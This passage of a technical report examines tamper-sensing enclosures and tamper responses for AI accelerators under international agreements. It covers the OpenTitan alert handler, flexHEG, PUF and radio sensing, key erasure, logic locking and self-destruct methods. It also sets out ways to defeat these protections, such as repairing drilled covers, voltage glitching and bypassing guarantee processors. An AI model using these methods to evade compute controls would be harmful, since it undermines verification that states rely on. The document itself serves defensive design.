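| 0 | Send the processor an interrupt it can't ignore | 1 cycle |
| 1 | Wipe secrets | 10 cycles |
| 2 | Lock the chip ("virtual scrap") | 10 cycles |
| 3 | Reset | About 4.3 billion cycles |

With these settings, a single alert is enough to start the sequence. At 100 million cycles per second, the chip would begin wiping its secrets well within a microsecond. Class A covers fatal faults in the encryption circuits, the key manager, the flash memory controller and other parts. The start-up program locks the settings for class A, but software that runs later may change the settings for class B.

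By default, alerts in classes C and D trigger no escalation, and class C includes the fatal alert from the circuit that manages the chip's sensors. Even if a chip has both a sensor and an alert handler, the sensor may therefore not trigger escalation. An inspector would also have to check how the manufacturer had configured them.

Altered firmware can start the same sequence. The flash memory has room for two firmware images, and the start-up program may try the other if the first is invalid and the boot policy allows it. If the program finds no image it can start, it raises an alert and shuts the chip down. It also switches off the cryptographic circuits and most of the memory, then waits in a loop that is hard to break out of.

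An attacker might cut the wires that carry alerts, so the alert handler tests its connections at unpredictable times and treats a missing reply as an alert. The circuits that carry out the responses also check for these tests. If the tests stop for too long, the circuits act without a signal from the alert handler, so disabling it would trigger the response. Most of the signals travel on pairs of wires that should always carry opposite values, which makes them harder to fake.

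Most of OpenTitan's response to tampering is temporary. According to the life-cycle controller's *Theory of Operation*, the chip doesn't write the locked state to permanent memory, so turning the power off and on again ends the lock. The key manager overwrites its working keys with random data, but the root key remains in one-time-programmable memory, and the chip loads it again at the next start. This wipe is therefore much less severe than an IBM card's zeroization, which permanently erases the card's secrets.

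OpenTitan has a permanent "scrap" state, in which the processor can't run at all. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the chip enters this state only as a deliberate step, not as an automatic defence. The step doesn't require the owner's consent, so designers adapting OpenTitan for an AI agreement would have to control who could order it. The chip can also become unusable if the permanent record of its state is damaged, because it treats any unrecognised value as invalid and allows no further functions.

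An AI chip could reuse the alert handler's classes, timers and connection tests. To make the response permanent, the chip's designers would have to store the root key in memory that the chip can erase, or let the final phase blow a fuse.

### Phones and AI accelerators

Samsung's Galaxy phones already blow a one-time fuse, known as the Knox warranty bit, if they start with unofficial system firmware. The phone still makes calls and runs most apps, but it permanently loses features such as Samsung Pay and Secure Folder (an encrypted area for private files), even if the owner reinstalls the official firmware.

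Samsung has sold hundreds of millions of phones with this fuse, so a mass-market product can respond to firmware changes automatically and irreversibly. The phone is a favourable case, though, because owners have typically had to unlock it on purpose before loading unofficial firmware, which makes accidental triggers unlikely. The penalty is also modest, since the rest of the phone keeps working. With a similar penalty, an AI chip might lose its ability to attest but keep computing, which wouldn't stop a forbidden training run.

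Current AI accelerators can check their firmware, but they don't appear to disable themselves permanently if a check fails. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot and attestation, and AMD's accelerators contain a security processor that validates firmware before loading it into other parts of the chip. Neither company appears to document an accelerator that erases its keys when one of these checks fails.

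Adding a response to firmware changes would probably be much easier than adding a sensing mesh, because the necessary circuits are small and similar ones already exist. The designers would have to decide where to put them. Under the NIST draft, a device that can't check or restore its own firmware may rely on another device in the same machine if the two communicate securely. A server's management controller could do this for an accelerator. But a hostile owner could then attack the controller or the connection, so putting the check inside the accelerator would be safer.

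Even a perfect firmware check relies on the chip's physical protection. Someone who opened the chip and read *S* could calculate the DICE key for any firmware, including the original, and use it to decrypt the operating key on another machine. Someone who could alter the circuits might bypass the signature check.

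## Can an AI accelerator be sealed in an enclosure that senses tampering?

An AI accelerator can probably be sealed in a tamper-sensing enclosure, but the enclosure would have to be very different from the wrapping on a bank's security card, because coolant and thick cables have to pass through it. Researchers have tested two newer kinds of sensing that might help, one on small circuit boards and the other on ordinary computers, but neither on an AI accelerator. A state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

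### The two parts of flexHEG

The most detailed public design is flexHEG, which combines a guarantee processor that checks rules with a secure enclosure. In Petrie and Aarne's technical report, the two parts work separately, so different parties could design and manufacture them. This would help if the parties didn't trust each other's factories.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the guarantee processor is the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the data centre's network. Data passing between the accelerator and the network would then go through the guarantee processor, which could block anything that broke a rule. Some operators already fit their own network controllers, so a third party might be able to supply one without redesigning the accelerator.

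An owner who could open the server might use a cable to bypass the guarantee processor. The enclosure therefore has to surround the accelerator, the guarantee processor and the connections between them. A barrier around the accelerator chip alone would suit a guarantee processor built into that chip, but it would leave a network controller elsewhere on the board exposed.

The enclosure also has to be cheap enough for data centres to accept. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers might tolerate a 1–2% increase in the cost of the whole system, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if political leaders strongly backed it.

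### Where to draw the boundary

Nvidia's NVL72 rack is a useful example because it has several natural boundaries for an enclosure. It holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, with two on each circuit board and two boards in each tray.

| Boundary | Chips exposed by one breach | Servicing | Surface to defend | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Technicians can reach everything except the chip | Smallest | Slowest, because the manufacturer has to build it in |
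| Circuit board | 2 | A fault on the board may mean replacing the whole board | Small | Slow, because each board needs its own design |
| Tray | 4 | Technicians can replace the tray but not open it | Medium | Faster, because trays have standard dimensions |
| Rack | 72 | A fault in any tray is out of reach | Large | Faster still |
| Data centre | Thousands | Technicians work inside the boundary | Largest | Fastest, using walls, locks and cameras |

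A small boundary limits the damage from a breach but takes longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An enclosure that fits a standard tray or rack could protect existing chips, and the same design might work for several manufacturers.

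The drawback of a large boundary is that something inside it will soon break. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. The company attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, which means there were at most 363 of these. At that rate, a single chip would have a problem about every six and a half years, a tray of four about every 20 months, and a rack of 72 about once a month.

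Fewer repairs would be needed than these figures suggest, because some faults clear after a restart and others affect cables or switches outside the tray. Still, a rack that nobody could open would probably lose several chips a year. The NVL72 could run with spares and a few dead chips more easily than Google's systems could, because each of its GPUs connects to central switches. In Google's systems, chips pass data along a grid, so one dead chip disrupts the routes around it.

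A data centre can hardly serve as a tamper-sensing enclosure, because technicians move around inside it every day and sensors at its walls couldn't distinguish a repair from an attack on a chip. Its guards and cameras are more useful as an outer layer. Petrie and Aarne also favour layers at smaller scales. Tampering with a chip-level enclosure would probably require advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine, and a larger enclosure around it would make it harder to bring that equipment close enough.

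### Heat, coolant and cables

A Blackwell B200 can give off 1,200 watts, roughly as much as a small electric heater, from a few square centimetres of silicon. Normally, a cold plate against the chip carries the heat away in liquid, though air-cooled servers use metal fins and fans instead. The designer can run the tamper-sensing barrier between the chip and the cold plate, or enclose both the chip and the cold plate.

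A barrier between them has to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

Δ*T* = *Pt*/(*kA*)

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Suppose 1,200 watts pass through 16 square centimetres of ordinary plastic film, which has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If the film is a tenth of a millimetre thick, the difference is 375°C, which would destroy the chip. A material that conducts heat 25 times better would reduce it to 15°C. The sensing layer would therefore need special materials, or would have to be far thinner than the resin-covered mesh on a bank's card.

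If the cooling parts go inside, the heat has to leave through the enclosure's walls. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam. The foam's winding channels would let air through but block a straight probe, and radio sensors could detect changes to the foam's shape. The foam would also resist airflow, so the fans might have to work harder.

Liquid cooling needs smaller openings because a litre of water carries far more heat than a litre of air. The four GPUs in a tray give off up to 4.8 kilowatts of heat. About seven litres of water a minute can remove that much while warming by 10°C. The pipes could pass through the barrier, perhaps with a similar porous layer inside them. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through a metal wall to a second loop outside. No liquid would then cross the barrier, but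 any pump inside would be one more part that nobody could repair.

Closed cooling loops look like the best option for a tray or rack. New high-density systems already use liquid cooling, and heat exchangers are familiar components. But somebody could drill through the heat-conducting metal wall, so the sensors would have to cover it too.

An attacker outside the enclosure could also try to read or alter data as it travels to or from the accelerator. As O'Gara and colleagues note, training the most advanced models depends on fast communication between accelerators. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes per second with the rest of the server.

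Encryption would protect data that leaves the enclosure, and how much has to be encrypted depends on what the enclosure surrounds. If each chip has its own enclosure, all its traffic with neighbouring chips has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take computing equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity, although dedicated circuits could do the work. If one enclosure surrounds an NVL72 rack, the traffic among its 72 GPUs stays inside, and only the much slower traffic to other racks needs encryption.

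### Meshes with a battery

The battery-backed meshes in hardware security modules vary a good deal in fineness. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compare two such products in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. An IBM card has a flexible envelope with tracks no more than 0.3 millimetres apart on its most sensitive layer, and the layout varies from card to card. An HP module has two rigid covers with tracks that form a single loop and are about a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart.

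Both designs earned level 4 certificates, so a certificate for an AI chip's enclosure would leave open how fine its mesh was.

The flexible envelope's battery needs upkeep, and the envelope may trigger falsely in transit. It also requires specialised manufacturing, so buyers may depend on a single supplier. The IBM 4765, which uses such an envelope, is rated for ambient temperatures of only 10°C to 35°C, and air leaving a busy AI server can be hotter than 35°C.

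### An enclosure that generates its own key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses small manufacturing differences to produce a key. If those differences are in the barrier, drilling through it changes the key. The device stores its secrets only in encrypted form. Each time it starts, it measures the barrier to obtain the key that decrypts them. It needs no battery because it has no stored key to protect while the power is off.

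In 2019, Immler and colleagues in Germany and Singapore published tests of such a cover. They made it from flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce. Sixteen transmitting electrodes cross 16 receiving electrodes, and a circuit under the cover compares the capacitance (the ability to hold electric charge) of neighbouring pairs at 128 points.

Across 115 covers, the differences typically varied by about 30 femtofarads, or 30 millionths of a billionth of a farad. Averaging ten measurements reduced the noise to about half a femtofarad. The researchers divided the range into 40 intervals, gave each point the value of its interval, and combined the values into a key. An error-correcting code allows for a few values that change with temperature or noise.

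A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one electrode of each kind. The transmitting electrodes work in eight pairs, so cutting one upsets 16 of the 128 values. Cutting a receiving electrode upsets another eight, one of which is already among the 16:

16 + 8 − 1 = 23

Each lost value adds at least 3.46 bits of uncertainty for an attacker, so 23 lost values add about 80 bits. That leaves about 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities, or a million billion billion.

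The researchers drilled several covers to test this. Every hole they left unrepaired did enough damage to prevent recovery of the key. The device would have detected the drilling sooner, because it also checks for broken tracks, but the researchers had to switch that check off to continue the experiment.

Repairs made the attack more promising. After the researchers reconnected the electrodes around a 5-millimetre hole, 18 values were still wrong, a loss of about 62 bits. After they repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight were wrong, a loss of about 28 bits. A computer could quickly search the roughly 200 million possibilities if the attacker had managed to read the other values. A second measurement, of each point's total capacitance, still revealed both repaired holes. The researchers had made the 5-millimetre repair easier than it would be in practice, for instance by mending the inner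 electrodes before mounting the cover.

These results are encouraging for a cover made from cheap, standard material, but they are limited. The cover was about 14 centimetres square. The researchers aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of the US standard and assumed that attackers would make holes of at least 0.3 millimetres. They tested three covers between −20°C and 60°C, without the resin that would normally secure them. Nothing under the covers produced nearly as much heat as an AI chip.

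A PUF enclosure has to tolerate changes caused by temperature but detect those caused by tampering. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma. An honest owner could lose the key on a warm day if the error correction is too weak, but stronger correction may also correct the damage from a carefully repaired hole, leaving the tampering undetected.

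Ageing could cause similar problems. Garb, Obermaier and Ferres designed FORTRESS, a hardware security module with a PUF envelope, so that it could measure the envelope again and create a new key. This would be useful in a bank. But under an agreement between rivals, an owner who could order a new measurement might damage the enclosure, repair it and register the repaired version as the original.

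PUFs have two further weaknesses that matter for AI chips. The first is that they are slow to measure. Immler and colleagues' circuit needed 384 milliseconds to measure the whole cover with averaging, and Petrie and Aarne warn that generating a key may take seconds. An attacker might read the key from a running chip faster than that, so a PUF enclosure needs faster sensors while the chip is on. The design in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) includes them.

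Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the key decrypts something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But if thousands of chips use the same firmware, a state needs only one unencrypted copy, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak. The key should therefore protect a secret that is different for every chip, and the chip's circuits should be designed not to work without that secret.

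### Listening for changes with radio

Radio sensing can cover a whole server without wrapping it in a mesh. One antenna inside the metal case sends a signal and another receives it after it has bounced off the walls and components. A needle pushed into the case changes the reflections. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues built a system that compares the received signal with a reference recorded when the case was intact (*Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021).

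At each frequency, the system compares the current signal strength *a* with the reference strength *b*:

*d* = 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>)

*d* is 0 if the two are equal and 0.2 if the signal has fallen to half its original strength. The system averages *d* over several hundred frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

The researchers first used a robot to push needles into an empty aluminium box. The system could detect a needle only 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. They then tested a running Dell server, which was harder because its fans, vibrations and changing temperature also affect the signal. For ten days, they varied the server's workload and repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. To reduce false alarms, the system ignored the 30% of frequencies that had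 varied most during normal operation.

With an expensive laboratory analyser, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the day. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions. Neither setup raised false alarms, but only because the researchers had set the threshold just high enough to avoid them in the same ten days of data, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

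The 117 positions also leave out 53 of the 170 where the needle could enter the server, most of them in an area that the two antennas covered poorly. More antennas might solve this. The system was less sensitive close to the walls, and the researchers tested only metal needles inserted through pre-drilled holes. They did not test whether an attacker who knew the system could evade it.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem with fans more closely. The researchers put a panel of 64 small reflectors, each switchable between two states, inside a desktop computer. They also used a much narrower frequency band, which would make it easier to comply with radio regulations. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick at 250 positions.

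| Fan and reflectors | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random reflector settings | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, random reflector settings | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, random reflector settings | Set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflectors adjusted to reduce the fan's effect | Set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

Without adjusted reflectors, the designers would have to choose between constant false alarms and missing most of the needles. Adjusting the reflectors almost removed the fan's effect, but the system still missed nearly a quarter of the needles. It missed none when the fan was off and it used the full range of frequencies. An air-cooled AI server has several powerful fans, so it would probably be harder to protect than this desktop. Liquid cooling might help by removing most of the fans, though the moving liquid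 could also disturb the signal.

The three kinds of sensing could be combined. For example, a mesh could cover a tray's solid walls while radio sensors monitor the foam in its air vents.

| | Battery-backed mesh | PUF cover | Radio sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the power is off | Keeps sensing on battery | Damage changes the key at the next start | Keeps sensing only with a battery |
| Size tested or sold | Small module | Cover 14 centimetres square | Whole server |
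| After an authorised repair | Needs a new enclosure | Needs a new cover | Can record a new reference |
| Main difficulty with AI chips | Lets little heat out | Heat changes the measurements | Fans disturb the signal, and some areas are poorly covered |

Radio sensing makes servicing easier because it can record a new reference. This carries the same risk as remeasuring a PUF, because whoever can approve a new reference can also approve an altered server.

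### How strong would it be against a state?

Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They know of no public break of the devices that held the top US rating when they wrote, but researchers have defeated other certified devices. Companies and governments keep most of the relevant knowledge secret. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate what it would cost a state to open each additional device.

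That cost matters more than whether a state can open one device, because a state that wants to escape limits on training needs thousands of working accelerators and has to remove the protection from each without destroying it. A spy agency that wants to steal an AI model, by contrast, may need to break into only one server.

The total cost can be written as

*C* = *F* + (*N*/*p*) × (*c*/*m* + (1 − *p*)*V*)

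Here *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *N* is the number of working chips the state wants, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each attempt costs *c* in labour and equipment. Each enclosure holds *m* chips, each worth *V*, and a failed attempt destroys all of them.

Suppose a state wants 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, and spends $100 million developing an attack. The other figures in the table are also invented, to show how the result changes.

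| Cost of each attempt | Chance of success | Chips per enclosure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 95% | 1 | $0.3 billion |
| $20,000 | 95% | 1 | $2.4 billion |
| $20,000 | 95% | 72 | $0.3 billion |
| $20,000 | 50% | 1 | $7.1 billion |

The state can open an enclosure in each of these cases. In the first, it recovers the chips for about a tenth of their value, so the enclosure offers little protection. In the last, the attack costs more than twice as much as the chips. As the third row shows, putting a whole rack in one enclosure can undo the benefit of making each attempt expensive.

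Time could be an even tighter limit than money. If each attempt took two days and the state had 100 suitable workstations, 100,000 attempts would take about five and a half years, and the chips would be out of date before then. If each enclosure held four chips, getting through the same number of chips would take about 16 months.

A software attack would undermine these calculations. If a state found a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware, it might be able to disable the rules on every chip without opening any enclosures. If the chips shared a secret, extracting it from one of them would have a similar effect. The enclosure adds a cost for each device only if every other way in is at least as expensive.

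States might also weaken the enclosure before anyone installs it. Petrie and Aarne point out that countries subject to an agreement may help design and manufacture the hardware, which would let them introduce subtle flaws. Open designs would let the other side look for such flaws, but makers of secure hardware often rely partly on secrecy, and Immler and colleagues expected that hiding details of their cover would make real attacks harder. In an agreement between rivals, it would be safer to assume that the attacker has the full design and plenty of samples to practise on.

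Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure is useful, even if it isn't perfectly secure, when it makes breaking the rules more trouble than it is worth, especially if inspections and intelligence agencies may also discover the attempt. This is a reasonable standard, but nobody can apply it with confidence until independent teams have measured how long an enclosure takes to open and how many chips survive.

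### Prototypes and funded projects

The flexHEG roadmap leaves the self-disabling enclosure for later. Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, which would start with a tamper-evident enclosure that an inspector can check. They estimate that adapting existing methods for this would take two to ten person-years and could produce something deployable within one to three years. If a promising way to resist an openly hostile state emerged, developing it could become a separate project, perhaps run by a government with access to classified research. They also mention an existing flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use but doesn't sense intrusion.

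Work since then has mostly addressed other parts of the system. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, that pairs commercial Nvidia GPUs with a separate security component. The component is meant to protect stored data and check that the surroundings are safe before the GPU can process critical information. Making an accelerator's operation depend on such a check is close to what flexHEG needs, but the component would still depend on sensors that could detect an intrusion.

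Another project tested the response to tampering rather than the sensing of it. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, a hardware developer with philanthropic funding reported experiments in physically destroying an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others left it intact. The developer left the connection to a tamper-detection system for future work.

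One team says it has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware, such as GPUs, that could enforce policies and disable itself after a violation. Its entry in the directory of PL Network, a network of technology projects, also reports philanthropic seed funding. The entry is undated and includes no detection rates, false alarm rates or cooling results, so it is little evidence of how well the hardware works.

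IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy proposal, recommends adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a guarantee processor to AI chips. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million in total for work that includes designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. A convincing test would run a modern accelerator in an enclosure at full power for months, then give a skilled team the design and enough copies to learn from failed attacks.

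## What should the chip erase or lock once it is triggered?

A chip whose sensors detect an intrusion could do anything from raising an alarm to destroying its own circuits. For an agreement between states, the main choice is between erasing the attestation key, which leaves the chip running but without proof that it follows the rules, and erasing the operating key, which stops it. Erasing only the attestation key is enough if other states would notice the missing proof and act before the owner could do much harm.

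### Five responses, from mildest to harshest

| Response | What the chip can still do | What then holds back an owner who is breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a local alarm | Everything | Nothing, unless somebody outside receives the alarm |
| Erase user data | Everything, once the owner reloads the data | Nothing |
| Erase the attestation key | Compute, but not prove anything about itself | The reaction of other states |
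| Erase the operating key | Nothing useful | The lack of a secret that the chip needs |
| Destroy circuits | Nothing, even with a new key | Physical damage |

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring*, point out that an intruder can block an alarm sent to a distant guard. Storing the alarm for a later inspection isn't much safer, because in many of the best attacks on seals, the intruder lets the seal detect the tampering and then deletes the record.

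Johnston and his co-authors, who tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed that a device erase a secret number when it detects tampering, instead of recording the tampering. Inspectors load the random number into the device and ask for it when they return. An intruder might delete a record of tampering, but can't restore a number that only the inspectors know. Erasing an attestation key works the same way, because the missing key is evidence of tampering.

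Erasing user data, such as an AI model, from the chip's memory can stop a thief who breaks into a server to steal it, but it does not stop an owner who is breaking an agreement and has other copies. Petrie and Aarne note that even when the attacker is a thief, somebody has to learn about the tampering, or the victim might later load new secrets onto a compromised chip.

### Losing the proof or losing the chip

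Suppose a state has 100,000 chips under an agreement and breaks into 20,000 of them. If those 20,000 lose only their attestation keys, they can still train a model at full speed. The other states can find out that the chips can no longer produce valid attestations, but they then have to decide how to respond. If the chips lose their operating keys, the state can't use them, whatever the other states decide.

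Erasing its keys could also stop a chip from exchanging data with intact chips. In the flexHEG design, chips that work together encrypt the data they exchange. The guarantee processor beside each chip looks up the public keys of the chips that should receive its data, generates a temporary session key, and sends each recipient an encrypted copy. A recipient needs its private key to decrypt that copy, so a tampered chip that has erased its private key along with its attestation key can't join the group.

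This keeps tampered chips out of honest clusters, but the state could still connect its 20,000 tampered chips to one another. With the enclosures open, it could bypass the guarantee processors and their encryption.

The chip should erase its session keys too. Petrie and Aarne's protocol gives each sender one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. An intruder who copied these keys from one chip could read everything its partners were sending, or fake messages from them, so the partners would need new session keys once they learned of the tampering.

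Even the milder response, erasing the attestation key, is a problem for existing chips. The factory burns an H100's attestation key into fuses, which keep their contents without power, so the erasure circuit used in a bank's security card would not work on it. A guarantee processor added later could keep its own attestation key in erasable memory.

### Why the chip has to need what the key protects

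Erasing an operating key disables the chip only if the key protects something the owner can't replace. Someone who forgets the password to an encrypted disk, for example, can put in a new disk and keep using the computer.

Erasing shared firmware would not be enough, because a state could try to run one leaked copy on every chip it had opened. Secure boot would not block that copy, because it would have the manufacturer's genuine signature.

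The chip's start-up program could refuse firmware that wasn't encrypted under that chip's own key. But an intruder inside the enclosure might get past this check by disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment. Petrie and Aarne note that designers can defend against this by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results.

Making the chip use the secret in its calculations is safer than making it check whether the secret is there. An attacker may be able to skip a check, but skipping a step doesn't reveal a missing secret.

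Petrie and Aarne also suggest protecting the chip's tuned coefficients, which are settings adjusted for each individual chip. One chip's coefficients might not work on another, so leaking them would do less damage than leaking the firmware. But a state with the manufacturer's tuning procedure could probably work out new coefficients for every chip.

A stronger option is to build the dependency into the circuits. Designers could add gates to many of the chip's calculation paths, each with a control bit that decides whether the gate flips a signal or passes it unchanged. The chip calculates correctly only if all the control bits are right. But factories print the same circuit on every chip of a given design, so the correct bits would be the same on all of them, and one leak would again be enough to defeat the lock on every chip.

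To make the secret specific to each chip, the factory could blow a random pattern of fuses *f* on each one and give it a matching secret *s*. The circuit would combine the two to get the control bits *c*:

*c* = *s* ⊕ *f*

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 if the two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the correct control bits are 1010.

| | Fuses | Secret | Control bits | Result |
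|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 with its own secret | 0110 | 1100 | 1010 | Works |
| Chip 2 with its own secret | 1011 | 0001 | 1010 | Works |
| Chip 2 with chip 1's secret | 1011 | 1100 | 0111 | Calculates wrongly |

A real design would need far more than four bits, because an attacker could try all 16 combinations. Each chip would encrypt its secret under its operating key, so erasing that key would make the secret unreadable. If the correct control bits leaked, a state would have somewhat less work to do, but it would still have to read the fuses on each chip, probably with a microscope, or rewire its gates.

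Engineers call the general technique logic locking. Researchers have worked out the control bits of many locked circuits by comparing their outputs with those of a working chip, so a design for AI chips would need to withstand that kind of analysis as well as a leak.

The operating key is also exposed while the chip uses it. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might read a key from the chip's wires or registers (small stores inside the processor) with tiny probes or a laser. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach these parts without first destroying the structure that generates the key.

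A running chip has already decrypted whatever it needs, so if the tamper response erased only the operating key, the chip might keep working until somebody turned it off. The response must also wipe the decrypted secret from working memory and reset the chip.

### Destroying the circuits

Physical damage doesn't depend on keeping anything secret, so a leak can't undo it. Petrie and Aarne outline three methods.

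| Method | How it disables the chip | What the design needs | Suitable for existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage surge | Capacitors, which store electric charge, release it into critical parts | Extra components near the chip, but no change to the main chip | Yes |
| Antifuses | A high voltage permanently makes connections across the chip | Thousands or millions of antifuses, and circuits that work only with the right pattern | No |
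| Reactive material | An electrical pulse ignites a material such as nanothermite, and the heat destroys components | Material on the chip's surface | Unclear, and the most experimental |

An antifuse starts as a gap in the circuit, and a high voltage turns it into a permanent connection. Spreading many antifuses across the chip makes repair impractical. Even if a laboratory could undo one connection a minute, undoing a million would take almost two years of continuous work. The spreading helps only if the chip's calculations depend on the antifuses in many places. If one circuit checked them all, an attacker could attack that circuit alone.

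The surge is the most practical option for existing chips, most of which can run without an operating key. But the capacitors would charge during normal operation and gradually lose their charge in storage, so an unplugged chip would need a battery to keep them charged. Designers would also have to show that the surge reliably destroys the chip, since some arrangements left the chip intact in the GPU experiments presented at BSides Las Vegas.

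Reactive material would sit between the chip and its cooling system, and could slow the removal of heat. Data centres and airlines would probably also object to thousands of devices designed to ignite.

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for permanent disablement. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes "penalty mechanisms" that prevent a thief from getting a nuclear explosion out of a stolen American weapon. Some use explosive charges to destroy essential components. Destroying the weapon's secret code is always a priority.

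Physical destruction can leave secrets behind. After one control device's protective explosive went off, testers found that chip fragments a millimetre across had survived. The designers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart, so that no fragment that size could hold a whole key. For the same reason, an AI chip should erase its keys before it destroys its circuits, so that the keys are gone even if the destruction fails.

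Designers of nuclear weapons assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several bombs to get one that worked, so a method that worked only 90% of the time would protect a bomb poorly. It may be enough for AI chips, because destroying 90% of the chips an intruder opened could make a forbidden training run too expensive.

### Seismic stations that destroyed their keys

The nearest treaty precedent is the monitoring of underground nuclear tests. Small explosions are hard to detect from far away, so American engineers designed seismic stations that would run unattended inside the monitored country. That country might alter the data to hide a test, and it might suspect that the station was sending the United States more than seismic data.

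*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), by Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a way to protect the data from forgery. The method combines two or more authentication systems, each contributed by a different party, so that each party has to trust only its own part. Everyone can read all the data, and nobody can forge it undetected unless all the parties work together. Simmons assumed, however, that the recording equipment existed and that cheating would involve only the data, which left protecting the keys inside the equipment as a separate problem.

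Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes the design of the National Seismic Station. For each second of data, the station calculated a short code from the data and a secret key, and sent the code with the data. It didn't encrypt the data, so the host could read everything that left the station. The station changed keys periodically and stored enough of them to last several years.

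The circuits that held the keys were down a borehole, near the seismometers. The station destroyed its keys if anyone tried to lift the equipment, which would come before any attempt to open it. A radiation shield prevented people from probing for the keys from outside.

Anderson describes another seismic design, with the sensors in a steel tube and the hole around it filled with concrete. The assembly was so solid that the seismometers would probably register any tampering. After both sides had sealed the package, it generated its own signing key, so that a country could not disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official had defected with the key. To guard against hidden functions, one side could build several packages and let the other take some apart.

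Later monitoring systems have used both mild and harsher responses to tampering. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes test-ban stations with locked vaults and an intrusion switch, whose status the station reports to people outside as an alarm. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a newer Sandia monitoring device that signs and numbers its messages. Its enclosure destroys the signing key when it detects tampering.

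These examples support erasing an attestation key, but they provide little evidence about erasing an operating key. A seismic station without its keys could still measure earthquakes, but its data would no longer convince anyone, and the host had little other use for the station. The owner of an AI chip may be happy to lose the attestation key if the chip still works.

### The "all OK" signal

An owner who has tampered with a chip is unlikely to report it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so somebody can investigate any chip that fails to send one. The signal could use the attestation key, so that a chip that had erased the key could no longer send it.

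Johnston and colleagues tested the same idea for nuclear security. They named it after the town criers who called out every hour that all was well, and whose silence would warn the town if invaders overpowered them. The device and a distant headquarters share a list of random numbers, and the device sends the next number every second, using each only once. If it detects an intrusion, it erases the list. A year's supply at one byte a second is about 32 megabytes.

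The researchers built a prototype from two laptops and cheap sensors and used it to guard a truck. It ran for 171 hours and detected all 16 intrusions in the main tests. Only one of 616,322 signals failed to arrive. But the intruders simply walked in, so the tests didn't show whether the system could resist a skilled attack.

Even this low rate of missing signals would matter in a large data centre. If 100,000 chips each sent a signal every second, they would send 8.64 billion a day, and about 14,000 of these would go missing at the truck's rate. With hourly signals, about four a day would go missing. The truck's rate is based on a single missing signal, which is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but any rule would have to tolerate some gaps.

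For the truck, the researchers argued that any gap long enough for an attack had to count as an intrusion. The rule for AI chips could be milder, because a correct signal after the gap would show that the key still existed. But somebody could have copied the key during the gap, so inspectors might still want to check chips with long or repeated gaps.

A chip may be silent because someone tampered with it, but it may also have failed, lost power, lost its network connection or been switched off by its owner. A state could therefore hide a few tampered chips among hundreds of broken ones. To address this, an agreement could require the owner to produce any silent chip for inspection within a few days. If inspectors found the enclosure intact, they could record the chip as broken. If the owner couldn't produce the chip, inspectors would have good reason to suspect diversion.

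The signal should travel only outwards, because a chip that needed a reply to keep running would in effect be operating under a licence.

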